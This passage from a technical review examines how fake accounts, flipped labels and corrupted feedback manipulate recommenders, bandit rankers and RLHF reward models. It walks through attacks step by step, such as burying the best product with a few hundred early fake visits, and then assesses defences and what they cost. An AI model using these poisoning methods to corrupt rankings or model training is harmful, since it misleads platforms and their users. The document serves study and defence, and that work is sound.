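Popular items have an even larger advantage in recent results. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that optimizes fake profiles against the least favorable of many slightly different models, so that they still work if the attacker has guessed the platform's model wrong. On MovieLens-1M, with fake accounts equal to 1% of real users, the best version against a confidence-weighted recommender raised the hit ratio of popular films from 8.71% to 14.33%, but that of unpopular films only from 0.26% to 0.58%. No version raised unpopular films above 0.62%. Popular films gained over 15 times as many percentage points, though less in relative terms.

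The paper's explanation is that unpopular items have unstable vectors that lie far from those of real users. This is compatible with each fake moving a rare item further. A film that ranks 25th for many people needs only a small push to enter their top 20, while one that ranks 3,000th can move a long way and still not be shown to anyone. The test also counts the bottom 80% of films as "unpopular", and many of those aren't particularly rare.

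Mao and colleagues divided Amazon books into four groups by popularity and used ten fake accounts to promote books from each group. The table shows how many percentage points the top-20 hit ratio rose for three recommenders.

| Target's popularity | Confidence-weighted | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 50th to 75th percentile | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
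| Bottom half | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Moderately popular books gained most on two of the three recommenders, perhaps because they start close enough to the top 20 for a small push to matter but don't already appear in many lists. The exact order of the groups is uncertain, because the 0.40 in the first column was 0.74 in the paper's detection test, which seems to use the same setting. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between groups.

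Whether rarely seen items are the easiest to corrupt also depends on the attack method. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) describes an attack that alters the histories of real users instead of adding accounts, and reports that it works on popular, moderately popular and unpopular items. The paper suggests that simpler methods may do worse on unpopular targets because they rely on finding similar items, and unpopular items have few.

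Few of these experiments include newly added items. Mao and colleagues removed books with fewer than five interactions. The Last.fm data contain only artists with at least ten ratings, so the "unpopular" artists had ten or eleven. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020), which introduced an attack used as a baseline in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, removed places with fewer than 15 check-ins. Researchers exclude these items because recommenders perform badly on them, but this leaves out the cases in which a few fakes should matter most.

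When an item has little honest data, a few fake labels can distort a learner's estimate of it, because each fake makes up a larger share of the total. Whether that distortion puts the item in front of many people depends on how far the item starts from the top of their lists.

### Shrinking estimates toward the average

A common remedy is shrinkage, which treats each item as if it already had some average votes:

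shrunk rate = (likes + m × average rate) / (impressions + m).

The prior, the platform's initial guess about the item, counts as m impressions. Suppose m is 50 and the average like rate on the platform is 0.55. The item with 11 likes from 20 impressions still has an estimate of (11 + 27.5) / 70 = 0.55, but three fake likes now raise it only to 0.57. The injector needs nine fake likes to pass a rival at 0.60, assuming the rival has so much data that shrinkage hardly affects its estimate.

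The same prior barely protects an established item. For an item with 1,000 honest impressions, it raises the number of fake likes an attacker needs from 126 to 132. The penalty λ in the one-number model shrinks estimates toward zero, much as a prior worth λ ratings would, so many recommenders already have a little of this protection.

Shrinkage also holds back new items whose labels are genuine. Without shrinkage, an item that 70% of people like would, on average, beat the rival from the start. Shrinkage delays this until there is enough evidence for the item, and an item that is only slightly better than the rival needs much more evidence.

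| Prior worth | Fake likes needed by the 55% item | Impressions needed by an honest 70% item | Impressions needed by an honest 62% item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 impressions | 9 | 26 | 126 |
| 500 impressions | 66 | 251 | 1,251 |

The last two columns use expected like rates, so an unlucky item would wait longer. Making the prior ten times stronger makes the attack about seven times as expensive, but it also makes the wait for an honest item about ten times as long. A seller with a good product and no budget for fakes may well do worse with a strong prior than with no prior.

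### Waiting for more data

A platform can also keep an item out of prominent places until it has, say, 200 impressions. The 55% item then needs 23 fake likes among the 200 to show a like rate above 60%. If the platform shows each new item 20 times a day, an honest seller waits ten days. That wait might be acceptable for a novel but not for Meta's ads, half of which would be gone by then.

The rule can even favor the injector if fake impressions count toward the minimum, because his accounts can visit the item directly and reach 200 on the first day. A better rule would count only responses from users the platform picked at random. If 1% of accounts are fake, a random sample of 200 would contain about two of them, so an injector couldn't concentrate his accounts on one item. However, real users would have to look at many untested items.

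### Borrowing evidence from similar items

A platform can use an item's content to learn about it before anyone has clicked. Zheng and colleagues convert the text, images or video of each ad into a series of codes that run from general to specific. The first code might stand for food, the first two together for pizza, and the first three for pizza ads in English. Ads that share codes also share part of their representation, so a new pizza ad starts with what the model learned from earlier ones, including those no longer in the system.

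This replaced a method that assigned ads to shared vectors at random, so a pizza ad might share a vector with a car insurance ad. In offline tests, most of the improvement came from long-tail ads. In production, the new features improved Meta's performance measure by 0.15% and made predictions for the same item more stable.

Zheng and colleagues didn't test the method against fabricated clicks. It should help as shrinkage does, but by pulling estimates toward the average for similar items instead of the platform's average. This penalizes a good item in a weak category. If the category's average like rate is 50%, the honest 70% item needs 51 impressions to pass the rival, instead of 26. An injector can also copy a successful product's description to get a better starting estimate, and fake clicks on one ad may affect other ads that share its codes.

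### Denoisers and rare items

Denoising can make the data on rare items worse by removing genuine interactions. Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias*, trained GMF on Yelp reviews and compared losses early in training. The losses of genuine interactions with rare items overlapped with those of noisy interactions and could be even higher. A method that discards high-loss records, like the truncated loss of Wang and colleagues, would therefore discard some genuine interactions with rare items.

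The researchers measure the effect with a ratio:

(average weight of popular items' clicks × their share of the log) / (average weight of rare items' clicks × their share).

If popular items receive 75% of the clicks and every click has full weight, popular items have 3 times the total weight of rare ones. If a denoiser reduces the average weight of a click to 0.9 for popular items and 0.6 for rare ones, this ratio rises to 4.5, and the model learns even less about rare items. Zeng and colleagues prove that the ratio rises whenever losses on rare items are systematically higher and the denoiser gives less weight to higher losses.

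Across three datasets and three recommenders, denoisers often reduced the number of different items that appeared in any user's top 50, though the paper doesn't claim that this always happens. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may not mean much.

Their remedy, popularity-aware denoising, makes the filter weaker for less popular items. If w is the weight from an ordinary denoiser, the new weight is

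(1 − s) + s × w,

where s is 1 for the most popular item and approaches 0 for the rarest. With the paper's usual settings, a click that the model considers only 1% likely keeps 40% of its weight on the most popular item. On an item with a hundredth of that popularity, it keeps 94%.

The new denoiser raised GMF's Recall@50 on Yelp to 0.0971, compared with 0.0857 for plain training and 0.0885 for the truncated loss. With LightGCN on the same data, plain training reached 0.1215 and beat every denoiser, including the new one, which reached 0.1140.

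Zeng and colleagues justify trusting clicks on rare items partly by arguing that someone who finds an obscure item may have a stronger interest in it. That is plausible for honest users, but a hired clicker finds the item because the seller sent him a link. The method would give his click nearly full weight on the items that take the fewest fake clicks to corrupt. The paper doesn't test the method against injected profiles.

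## What changes when the system keeps learning from what it shows?

A live recommender trains on past clicks, uses the result to choose what people see next, and then trains again on their responses, so most of its new data is about items it already ranks highly. Many people see an item it overrates, and their lack of interest corrects the mistake, but few people see an item it underrates, so the platform collects little evidence that could correct that estimate.

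The standard model of this loop is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K options and observes only that option's reward. For a recommender, an option is an item, a round is a visitor and the reward is a click. Regret is the number of clicks the learner loses compared with always showing the best item. A learner that gets stuck on a worse item has linear regret, because it keeps losing clicks at the same rate. The regret of good algorithms grows only with log T, so the loss per visitor shrinks toward zero.

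A popular algorithm of this kind, upper confidence bound (UCB), shows the item with the highest value of

click rate so far + √(2 log t / m),

where t is the number of visitors so far and m is the number who saw the item. The second term is an exploration bonus, which keeps UCB trying items with little data until they are very probably worse.

### Random errors only slow the learner down

Random flips at rate η multiply the gap between two items' click rates by 1 − 2η but, as before, don't change their order. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) explain in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* that to tell two items apart, a learner has to show each on the order of log T/Δ² times, where Δ is the gap between their click rates. With random flips, this becomes log T/((1 − 2η)²Δ²). The extra factor of 1/(1 − 2η)² is the same as for a fixed log. Regret rises by the same factor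 but still grows only with log T.

The result is different if errors occur at random times but an adversary chooses their content. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) considers an adversary who controls each round with probability η. The adversary can shift every item's observed click rate by up to η in either direction, and the regret bound includes a term of ηT, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds T.

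### How a few hundred fakes can bury the best product

An injector with a limited supply of fakes can also cause linear regret if he uses them early. Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, show this with two products. Real visitors always click on product one if they see it, and they click on product two half the time. They look only at the top position, so the platform gets no honest data on the other product. The injector wants product two on top, and his fake visitors arrive first:

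- For 2 log² T visits, they click on nothing.
- For the next 2 log² T visits, they click on product two whenever it is on top, and never on product one.
- After that, all visitors are real.

With a million visitors, this takes about 760 fakes, or less than 0.1% of the total. UCB shows each product about 190 times in the first phase and records no clicks. Product one's score then cannot rise above about 0.38 during the million visits. Product two's score stays above that, because real visitors click on it half the time. UCB therefore almost certainly never shows product one again, and the platform loses about 500,000 clicks.

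The lasting damage comes from visits in which a fake user saw product one and did nothing. Lykouris and colleagues describe the same trick in advertising, where a bot keeps making searches that trigger a competitor's ad and never clicks on it. Fake clicks on product two alone would not have worked, because UCB would have shown product two to real visitors, whose responses would soon have brought its estimate back to one half.

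Golrezaei and colleagues prove that on the order of log² T fakes can make UCB's regret grow linearly in T. The result also covers the versions of UCB that rank whole lists, since these reduce to ordinary UCB when there are only two products.

### Ranking a whole page

The full model describes a page of n products. A real visitor starts at the top and clicks on each product she reaches with a probability specific to that product. She stops if she clicks, and otherwise either leaves, with a probability that depends on the position, or moves on to the next one. Researchers call this a cascade model. The platform sees which product she clicked on, if any, and how far down she got.

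A fake click on the fifth product therefore counts in favor of that product and as a rejection of the four above it. The injector can base each fake visit on everything that has happened so far, and the platform can't tell fake visits from real ones. His only limit is a corruption budget of F visits. Regret counts only the clicks of real visitors.

### Wider confidence intervals

If the platform knows F, it can use an algorithm called Fake-Aware Ranking (FAR). FAR puts an interval around each product's observed click rate that extends in both directions by

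√(log(2nT/δ) / m) + F/m,

where m is the number of visitors who examined the product and δ is a small allowance for bad luck. The first term covers sampling error. The second covers the fakes, since F false records among m can't move an average by more than F/m. With 1,000 fakes and 100,000 observations, that is one percentage point.

FAR ranks one product permanently above another only once their intervals no longer overlap. When it can't yet separate products, it puts the one with the least feedback highest. A product that fake visitors have pushed down therefore keeps getting shown until honest visitors outweigh them.

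Golrezaei and colleagues summarize the regret as O(log T + F), which treats the number of products and the gaps between them as constants. The extra width slows the platform's learning even if no fakes turn up. With F set to 1,000, the intervals of two products whose click rates differ by five percentage points would overlap until at least 40,000 visitors had examined each.

### Learners that run at different speeds

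A second algorithm, Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC), is for platforms that don't know F. It runs log₂ T learners in parallel and assigns each visitor to one of them at random. Learner ℓ gets each visitor with probability 2^−ℓ, except that the first learner also takes any visitors left over. A million visitors would mean about 20 learners. If 1,000 of those visitors are fake, the tenth learner gets about 977 visitors, of whom one is fake on average.

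This sampling lowers the number of fakes that a learner receives but not their share of its data. A small fixed margin is enough for a learner that receives few fakes, and for any F, some learner is slow enough for that margin to work. The injector can't aim his fakes at the slow learners, because the platform draws a learner at random for each visit.

The slow learners are reliable but rarely choose the ranking, so FORC copies their conclusions to all the faster ones. If this gives a learner contradictory conclusions, such as product one beating product six and product six beating product one, FORC stops using the rankings of that learner and all faster ones. Slow learners also use the faster learners' data, with each of those records counting for only 2^−ℓ. For a learner with 2^ℓ at least as large as F, all the fakes in that data together count as at most one record.

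The summary bound for FORC is O(F log T). The full theorem also has a log² T term, which remains when there are no fakes.

### What happened in simulation

Golrezaei and colleagues simulated two million visitors who each looked at the top four of ten products. About 20,000 visitors (1%) were fake, but they came early and made up three-quarters of roughly the first 26,000. They promoted the sixth- and seventh-best products by first withholding clicks and then clicking only on those two.

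The ranking version of UCB did best at first, then settled on a page that included the promoted products and kept losing clicks until the end. FAR and FORC started more slowly but recovered. FORC lost fewer clicks than FAR, even though only FAR had information about F. In one run, FORC's first learner ranked the promoted products at the top after 50,000 visits. By 150,000 visits, the fourth learner had established that product one beat product six, which contradicted the first learner's ranking and eliminated it.

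The simulation is better evidence for these algorithms than the theorems, at least at this scale. With ten products and 20,000 fakes, the proven limit on FAR's regret is over seven million clicks, but only two million people visit. FORC's limit is larger still. The simulated algorithms also used narrower intervals than the theorems require. The data were synthetic. The researchers expect all three algorithms to do better against fakes that arrive later and always click.

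### The unavoidable cost of a corruption budget

FORC's parallel learners come from work by Lykouris and colleagues, who introduced the general version of this problem. In each round, an adversary can change the rewards before the learner sees one of them. The adversary's budget, C, is the largest change to any item's reward in each round, summed over all rounds. If rewards are clicks, C is the number of corrupted rounds.

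Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose one item always gets a click and the other never does, and the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can do no better than pick at random in those rounds, so it loses about C/2 honest clicks, even if it is given C in advance.

Algorithms that discard items are especially fragile. Active arm elimination shows all items in rotation and permanently drops any that look clearly worse. An adversary can get the best item dropped by corrupting on the order of log T early rounds. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an item. It works in periods, each about four times as long as the last, and shows even weak-looking items a few times in each. It decides how often to show each item using only the previous period's data, so the effect of early corruption fades. Its regret is the usual regret without corruption plus a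 term of order KC, whereas the earlier algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues multiplied the usual regret by about KC.

Some bandit algorithms, such as Exp3, have regret of order √T however much the adversary corrupts, but this guarantee counts fake clicks as rewards. Gupta and colleagues point out that such an algorithm can lose clicks from honest visitors at a constant rate and offset the loss in the regret calculation with fake clicks, which don't help a platform that wants to please real visitors.

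*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists later extensions, including one to comparisons between pairs of items. It describes itself as the first work on cascade models with adversarial corruption, though the work by Golrezaei and colleagues on fake users seems to fit that description.

### Attackers who see each choice first

In these models, the adversary commits to his corruption before he knows which item the learner will pick. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees the choice and the true reward first. Whenever the learner picks an item other than his target, he lowers the recorded reward just enough to make that item look worse than the target. The learner then tries the other items less and less often, so he rarely has to act. Against UCB, and against a simpler method that occasionally shows a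 random item, he can get his target shown in almost every round while the total amount he changes the rewards grows only with log T. If he raised the target's rewards instead, he would have to change the reward in nearly every round.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) describes a later attack that works without knowing the platform's algorithm. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) build on such results to show that if an algorithm's regret without an attack is R, an attack budget on the order of R is enough to make its regret linear. An algorithm that learns more efficiently from honest visitors can therefore be attacked with a smaller budget.

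Choosing at random doesn't protect the system against this attacker, because he acts after the random choice is made. The table compares how much harm each kind of corruption does, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Corruption | Effect on regret |
|---|---|
| Random flips at rate η | Multiplies the clean cost by 1/(1 − 2η)² |
| Adversary controls a random share η of rounds | Adds up to ηT |
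| Budget C, adversary acts before the choice | Adds at least C; BARBAR's bound adds KC |
| Budget C, attacker acts after the choice, learner knows C | Adds KC |
| Budget C, attacker acts after the choice, learner doesn't know C | Adds KC² to a clean cost of √(KT), for one algorithm |

For the algorithm in the last row, Wang and colleagues note that a budget of order √T can cause linear regret.

An insider could attack this way, as could malware that alters what a real person's device reports. A click farm is a weaker attacker because it can only add records. Its workers can see the page before choosing what to click, but each page they view uses up a fake visit.

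### Comparisons instead of clicks

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) extends the idea of a corruption budget to agents that learn a task from people's preferences. After each attempt, a person compares it with one fixed reference attempt. An adversary sees the person's answer and may flip it, up to C times in T attempts.

The aim is to do well in bad cases, so the score is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. When the agent knows how its actions affect its surroundings, regret is, apart from logarithms and smaller terms, of order

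(d/κ) × √(T/α) + dC/(κα).

Here d is the number of features that describe an attempt, and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into choice probabilities. The first term comes from learning from honest comparisons, and the second comes from the flips. Looking only at the worst 10% of outcomes multiplies the first term by about 3 and the second by 10, because a few false labels can distort the estimate of those outcomes.

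The algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when the agent has little data on the features in which its attempt differs from the reference, because a false label would do the most damage there. It sets the weight before the answer arrives, so flipping the answer can't change the weight. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the algorithm consistently had lower regret than the same method without weights.

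The assumptions are strong. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the curve that links scores to choices must be known. The Bradley-Terry formula qualifies if scores are bounded, but if some preferences are 99% certain, κ is at most about 0.01, which makes both terms at least a hundred times as large as they would be at κ = 1. The developer must also supply an upper limit on C, and a platform with anonymous voters probably has no good way to get one.

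### Endless budgets and changing tastes

All the guarantees for a budget of F or C are useful only if the budget is small compared with the number of rounds, T. A seller who buys fake visits every month has no fixed budget. If 1% of visitors are always fake, F is 0.01T, and the bounds grow in proportion to T. FAR's margin F/m also stops shrinking. It stays at ten percentage points for a product that a tenth of visitors examine, so FAR may never separate that product from its close competitors.

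The bandit models also assume that each item has one true click rate that never changes. For example, Lykouris and colleagues count bad reviews of a restaurant as corruption if they were written while construction next door made it less pleasant. Someone choosing where to eat during the construction would probably want the ranking to reflect those reviews.

Golrezaei and colleagues contrast their fixed target with separate research on rewards that drift over time. A platform can follow such drift by giving old data less weight, which also reduces the effect of old fake data. But an injector then has less honest data to outweigh. If the platform ranks items by their last 1,000 impressions, moving the 55% item from the earlier examples past its 60% rival takes about 112 fake likes in every 1,000 impressions, no matter how many honest people saw the item before that. The injector also has to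 keep buying fake likes to keep the item there.

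## Which methods hold against worst-case corruption, and at what cost?

FAR and FORC work against any fake visits within a budget, but they estimate only one click rate per product. Most recommenders and reward models estimate many parameters, which gives someone injecting fake data many more ways to avoid detection.

### Filtering in many dimensions

Suppose a platform describes each account by 100 features, such as how often it watches comedies, and wants to know the average of each feature across honest accounts. For simplicity, suppose also that the features are independent among honest accounts and that each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

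With 5% fakes, taking the median of each feature separately limits the error on each one to the 0.07 that Loh calculated. But the fakes can shift all 100 features at once, and by Pythagoras's theorem the estimate is then off by √100 × 0.07 = 0.7 in total. With 10,000 features, it is off by 7.

The fakes can look ordinary on each feature. Suppose each is 1.5 standard deviations above the honest average on all 100 features. About 13% of honest accounts are at least that far from the average on any given feature, and the feature's variance rises only from 1 to 1.06. But along the diagonal direction, which combines all the features, the fakes are 15 standard deviations from the honest average, and the variance rises to 11.6.

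*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) is one of the papers that introduced an algorithm based on this, known as filtering:

1. Calculate the average of the records and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what honest data would produce, stop and report the average.
3. Otherwise, remove the records that lie farthest out in that direction and return to step 1.

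Stopping at step 2 is safe because fakes can't move the average far without increasing the variance. If a share ε of fakes moves the average by D, they must lie D/ε from the honest center on average, which adds at least (1 − ε)D²/ε to the variance. With 5% fakes and a shift of 0.75, that minimum is about 10.7. The filter also removes some honest records, but the 2016 paper proves that each pass brings the sample closer to the clean one.

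*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) gives the remaining error for normally distributed data under strong contamination as order ε√log(1/ε). With 5% of the data corrupted, this is about 0.09 before constant factors, regardless of the number of features. In the experiments of *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the filter's error was almost indistinguishable from sampling error, while the error of every earlier method grew with the number of features.

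But to set the filter, the engineer has to know how much honest data varies. If the true variance is 1 but the filter accepts a variance of up to 2, the same 5% of fakes can move the average by 0.24. The variance of honest click histories isn't known in advance, and their distribution is rarely close to normal.

### Tables with corrupted users

Matrix completion fills in the empty cells of a recommender's user-item table by assuming that a few patterns explain most people's tastes. In 2011, Yudong Chen, Huan Xu and co-authors published a version that tolerates corrupted users. It splits the table into two parts, one with few patterns and one that is zero for most users, and adds a penalty for each user who appears in the second. Users whose ratings don't fit the patterns end up in the second part, whatever those ratings are.

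The method can provably recover the honest users' part of the table exactly, even if a constant fraction of the users are manipulators. But with that many manipulators, a constant fraction of the cells must also be filled, and honest ratings have to fit the patterns. MovieLens-100k, which is unusually dense, has ratings in only about 6% of its cells.

### Limiting what each account can do

The influence limiter, which Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami introduced in 2007, predicts what one target person will like and gives every other rater a reputation based on how much their ratings help with those predictions, without trying to identify fakes. Reputations start small. A rater who starts at 0.01, for example, can move the prediction only 1% of the way to where the ordinary recommender would put it after seeing the same rating.

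Suppose the system gives an item a 50% chance of pleasing the target, and a fake rater with a starting reputation of 0.01 submits a rating that would raise this to 100%. The limiter raises it only to 50.5%. If the target dislikes the item, the squared error increases from 0.250 to 0.255. The rater loses 0.01 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.0075 of his reputation, which is more than the 0.005 of harm he did. If the target likes the item, the rater's reputation rises by less than he improved the prediction. His total harm, minus any help he gave, can therefore never exceed his starting reputation.

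A thousand fake accounts that each start with a reputation of 0.01 could still do up to 10 units of harm in total. Starting everyone at 0.0001 reduces this to 0.1. A rater who is always right when the system is at 50% gains 25% in reputation each time, so he needs 21 such ratings to reach full influence from 0.01 and 42 from 0.0001. Like shrinkage for new items, the lower starting reputation holds back honest newcomers, but it only doubles their wait while it cuts the maximum harm a hundredfold.

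Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any system that limits n fake identities to c units of damage must discard information from each genuine rater, in an amount that grows at least as fast as log(n/c). The limiter also requires later feedback on whether the target liked the item, and a click is imperfect evidence of that.

### How many recommendations survive

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns any recommendation algorithm into one with a guarantee by running it many times on random subsets of users. With the paper's standard settings for MovieLens-100k, each of 100,000 recommenders is trained on 200 of the 943 users and suggests one film to each of those 200. Each user then gets the ten films suggested to them most often.

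Fake users can influence only the subsets that contain them. The proof takes the worst case for those subsets and counts how many items from a chosen set must still be in the user's top ten. The chosen set can be the recommendations from before the attack, or items the user is known to like. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and everyone's ratings, and even if each fake user rates every film.

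The share of subsets containing at least one fake user rises quickly with the number of fakes, reaching about 91% with ten. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds only up to a maximum number of fakes, even if the votes are as favorable as possible. The table lists this maximum for the standard settings.

| Recommendations guaranteed to survive | Most fakes, 943 users | Most fakes, 6,040 users |
|---|---|---|
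| 8 of 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 of 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 of 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 of 10 | 10 | 27 |

Guarantees for real users are weaker because their votes are spread over many films. They still improve on an earlier guarantee for image and text classifiers, which certified nothing against even one fake user when Jia and colleagues adapted it and tested it on the larger MovieLens-10M.

Smaller subsets raise the limit. With 50 users per subset instead of 200, the last entry for the smaller dataset would rise from 10 to 46. But each recommender would then learn from only 50 people, and Jia and colleagues expect accuracy to suffer if subsets get very small.

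PORE covers untargeted attacks, which try to make recommendations worse in general. A seller who wants one item in as many lists as possible could still succeed, because even a guarantee that eight of ten recommendations survive leaves two places open in every list. Jia and colleagues leave a guarantee against this kind of promotion to future work.

### Malicious labelers

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) distinguishes between adversarial and strategic labelers of the preferences that train language models. An adversarial labeler may do anything within a budget, while a strategic one misreports their real preferences only when this gets them a model they like better.

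Debmalya Mandal and co-authors (2024) study an adversary who corrupts a share ε of the comparisons. As Kleine Buening and colleagues point out, this adversary can change the recorded behavior as well as the label. The method estimates a set of reward functions that could plausibly have produced the data, then trains the policy that does best under the least favorable of them. The strength of the guarantee depends on how well the data cover the situations that matter, so it offers little on a topic with few comparisons.

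Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow only false labels and treat them as rare exceptions. Their method, R3M, adds a correction δ to the Bradley-Terry formula, with a separate δ for every label:

P(recorded preference) = σ(score of preferred − score of rejected + δ).

Training adjusts the scores and the corrections together, and every unit of δ costs a penalty of λ. The best correction for a given pair is

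δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − score difference, 0).

With λ = 0.3, for example, δ is zero if the model already scores the preferred answer at least 0.85 higher than the other. Otherwise, δ is the amount needed to bring the gap up to 0.85. This limits any label's pull on the scores to 0.3, whereas in ordinary training a label that contradicts the model by 2 points has a pull of 0.88. Trim-K, by comparison, does not take into account whether a label contradicts the model.

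Limiting the influence of each label doesn't protect against many corrupted labels that agree with each other. In the vaccine example, R3M would probably treat the few correct labels as the exceptions.

R3M's theorem assumes a fixed list of prompts and answers, and bounded scores and corrections. If s of n labels are corrupted, the average squared error in score differences is at most a constant times s/n, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. This bound approaches zero only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than n, which isn't the case if someone always fabricates 1% of all labels.

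The constants are also large. The proof multiplies s/n by at least 256, so with 1% false labels it allows a typical error of 1.6 in log-odds, enough to turn an even split into 83:17. This error is averaged over the whole log, so an attack concentrated on one topic could cause much larger errors there.

The theorem also sets the penalty to a value equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above, where every δ is zero. Its guarantee therefore holds equally for ordinary training with bounded scores, so it doesn't show that the corrections help.

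The experiments are better evidence for these methods. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots from comparisons and flipped the clearest preferences in each batch. The scores below are fractions of the score an agent achieves when trained on the true reward.

| Task | 6.25% flipped: plain / R3M | 12.5% flipped: plain / R3M | 25% flipped: plain / R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.21 |
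| Ant | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of the nine cases, although the spread between runs was often larger than the difference between the two methods. Both methods failed when a quarter of the labels were flipped.

### Labelers who exaggerate

A self-interested labeler can do damage without intending to. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two labelers and two options, which could be two styles of chatbot answer. Suppose the first labeler cares only about brevity and the second only about sources. Style A scores 1/2 on both, and style B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on sources. The average across the labelers is 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B, so a system that maximizes the average picks A.

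The first labeler can do better by pretending to dislike sources as much as he likes brevity. His reported value for A falls to 0, and B's reported average, 0.375, is now higher than A's, 0.25. He gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second labeler gets nothing.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. A classic result from voting theory is that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed labeler or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this to prove that, with k labelers, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. But they also show that a single strategic labeler can make an existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

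Their compromise is to make lying nearly pointless. The algorithm estimates how much each labeler values each feature, with a margin of uncertainty, and takes the median for every feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable values within the margins. With d features and n labels per person, a labeler can gain at most on the order of √(d/n) by lying. The policy falls short of the best one by at most about

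√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

ignoring constants, logarithms and how well the labels cover the options. With 100 labelers and 10 features, the second term falls to 1 only when each person has supplied 100,000 labels.

The guarantee also assumes that the system can set every feature independently, but in the example it can only be briefer by giving up sources. The median still fails if someone controls more than half of the labeler accounts.

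### What the guarantees cost

All these methods need some limit on the corruption. A filter set for 5% fakes has no guarantee at 6%, and an anonymous platform can't count its fakes. This is less of a problem for PORE, which can be trained without choosing a limit. An engineer can calculate afterward how many recommendations would survive one fake, or twenty, and decide whether that is enough. But the calculation assumes the original ratings are clean, so a platform can't apply it directly to a log that already contains fakes.

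Any fixed limit on fake accounts also fails once an attacker can afford enough accounts to exceed it. PORE tolerates more fakes on a larger platform, because its limit is roughly 2.4 times the number of users divided by the number of people in each subset. With a million users and subsets of 500, the limit is about 4,800 fakes, more than most of the campaigns on Facebook used. But a platform of that size also needs more computation. A user gets votes only from recommenders whose subsets include her, so 100,000 recommenders would give her an average of 50 votes. The average was about 8,300 in the tests with 6,040 users, and matching it would take some 17 million recommenders. The influence limiter handles cheap accounts better, because the time honest raters must wait grows only with the logarithm of the number of fakes.

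Honest minorities are harder to protect. Suppose that 3% of a platform's users speak a regional language and that their viewing habits are 15 standard deviations from everyone else's in some direction. They add about 6.5 times everyone else's variance in that direction, and a filter set for 5% fakes would remove many of them. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) notes that defenses that clean the data inevitably lose normal records to catch most of the fakes. This may be partly because fakes aren't always outliers. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) plotted the fake users from several attacks and found that they were often mixed in with normal ones.

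A platform could instead filter each language group separately, though fewer fake accounts are enough to corrupt a smaller group. It could also verify a sample of the accounts that the filter flags for removal, and keep the group if they belong to real people. Methods that delete nobody avoid the worst of this, but they can still leave a minority with little influence. If ten of 943 users share an unusual taste, a PORE subset of 200 that includes one of them contains, on average, only about two of the other nine. With a median, the preferences of 40% of labelers can have no effect on the result.

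The loss of accuracy on clean data is perhaps the most exaggerated of these costs. On MovieLens-1M, PORE lowered the share of top-ten recommendations that users liked from 27.0% to 26.3% with one algorithm and raised it from 32.4% to 36.3% with another. However, these tests used larger subsets than the standard settings. The equivalent test on MovieLens-100k used subsets of 300 users, which lowers the limit on fake users from ten to six. R3M also did well on data without added errors. Llama 2 trained with R3M on real dialogue preferences beat the model it started from 64.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for plain DPO, although the test had only 800 prompts.

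*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* argues that robustness and accuracy can improve together. Its method trains a recommender to perform well even after small harmful changes to its user and item vectors. The paper reports that recommendations improved by 13.84% on average over the underlying recommender, and that attacks succeeded 44.92% less often than against the best competing defense. Its proofs show lower error than ordinary training, but only for a simplified system with one item and normally distributed users, and they don't bound the damage an arbitrary attack can do.

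A guarantee can be tighter if it covers fewer kinds of corruption. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) describes a recommender for new videos that is robust to any change in a video's cover or title. At one setting, it guarantees that such a change can gain at most 7.5 points on the paper's measure, only 1.4 times what the strongest attack in the tests gained. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the video itself or fake clicks.

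## What follows for language models trained on user feedback?

Chatbots and coding assistants are now trained partly on feedback from their users, and this feedback may have the same weaknesses as click logs. How much this matters depends on how developers use the feedback. Outsiders can't check that, but several developers have described what they do.

### What developers say they train on

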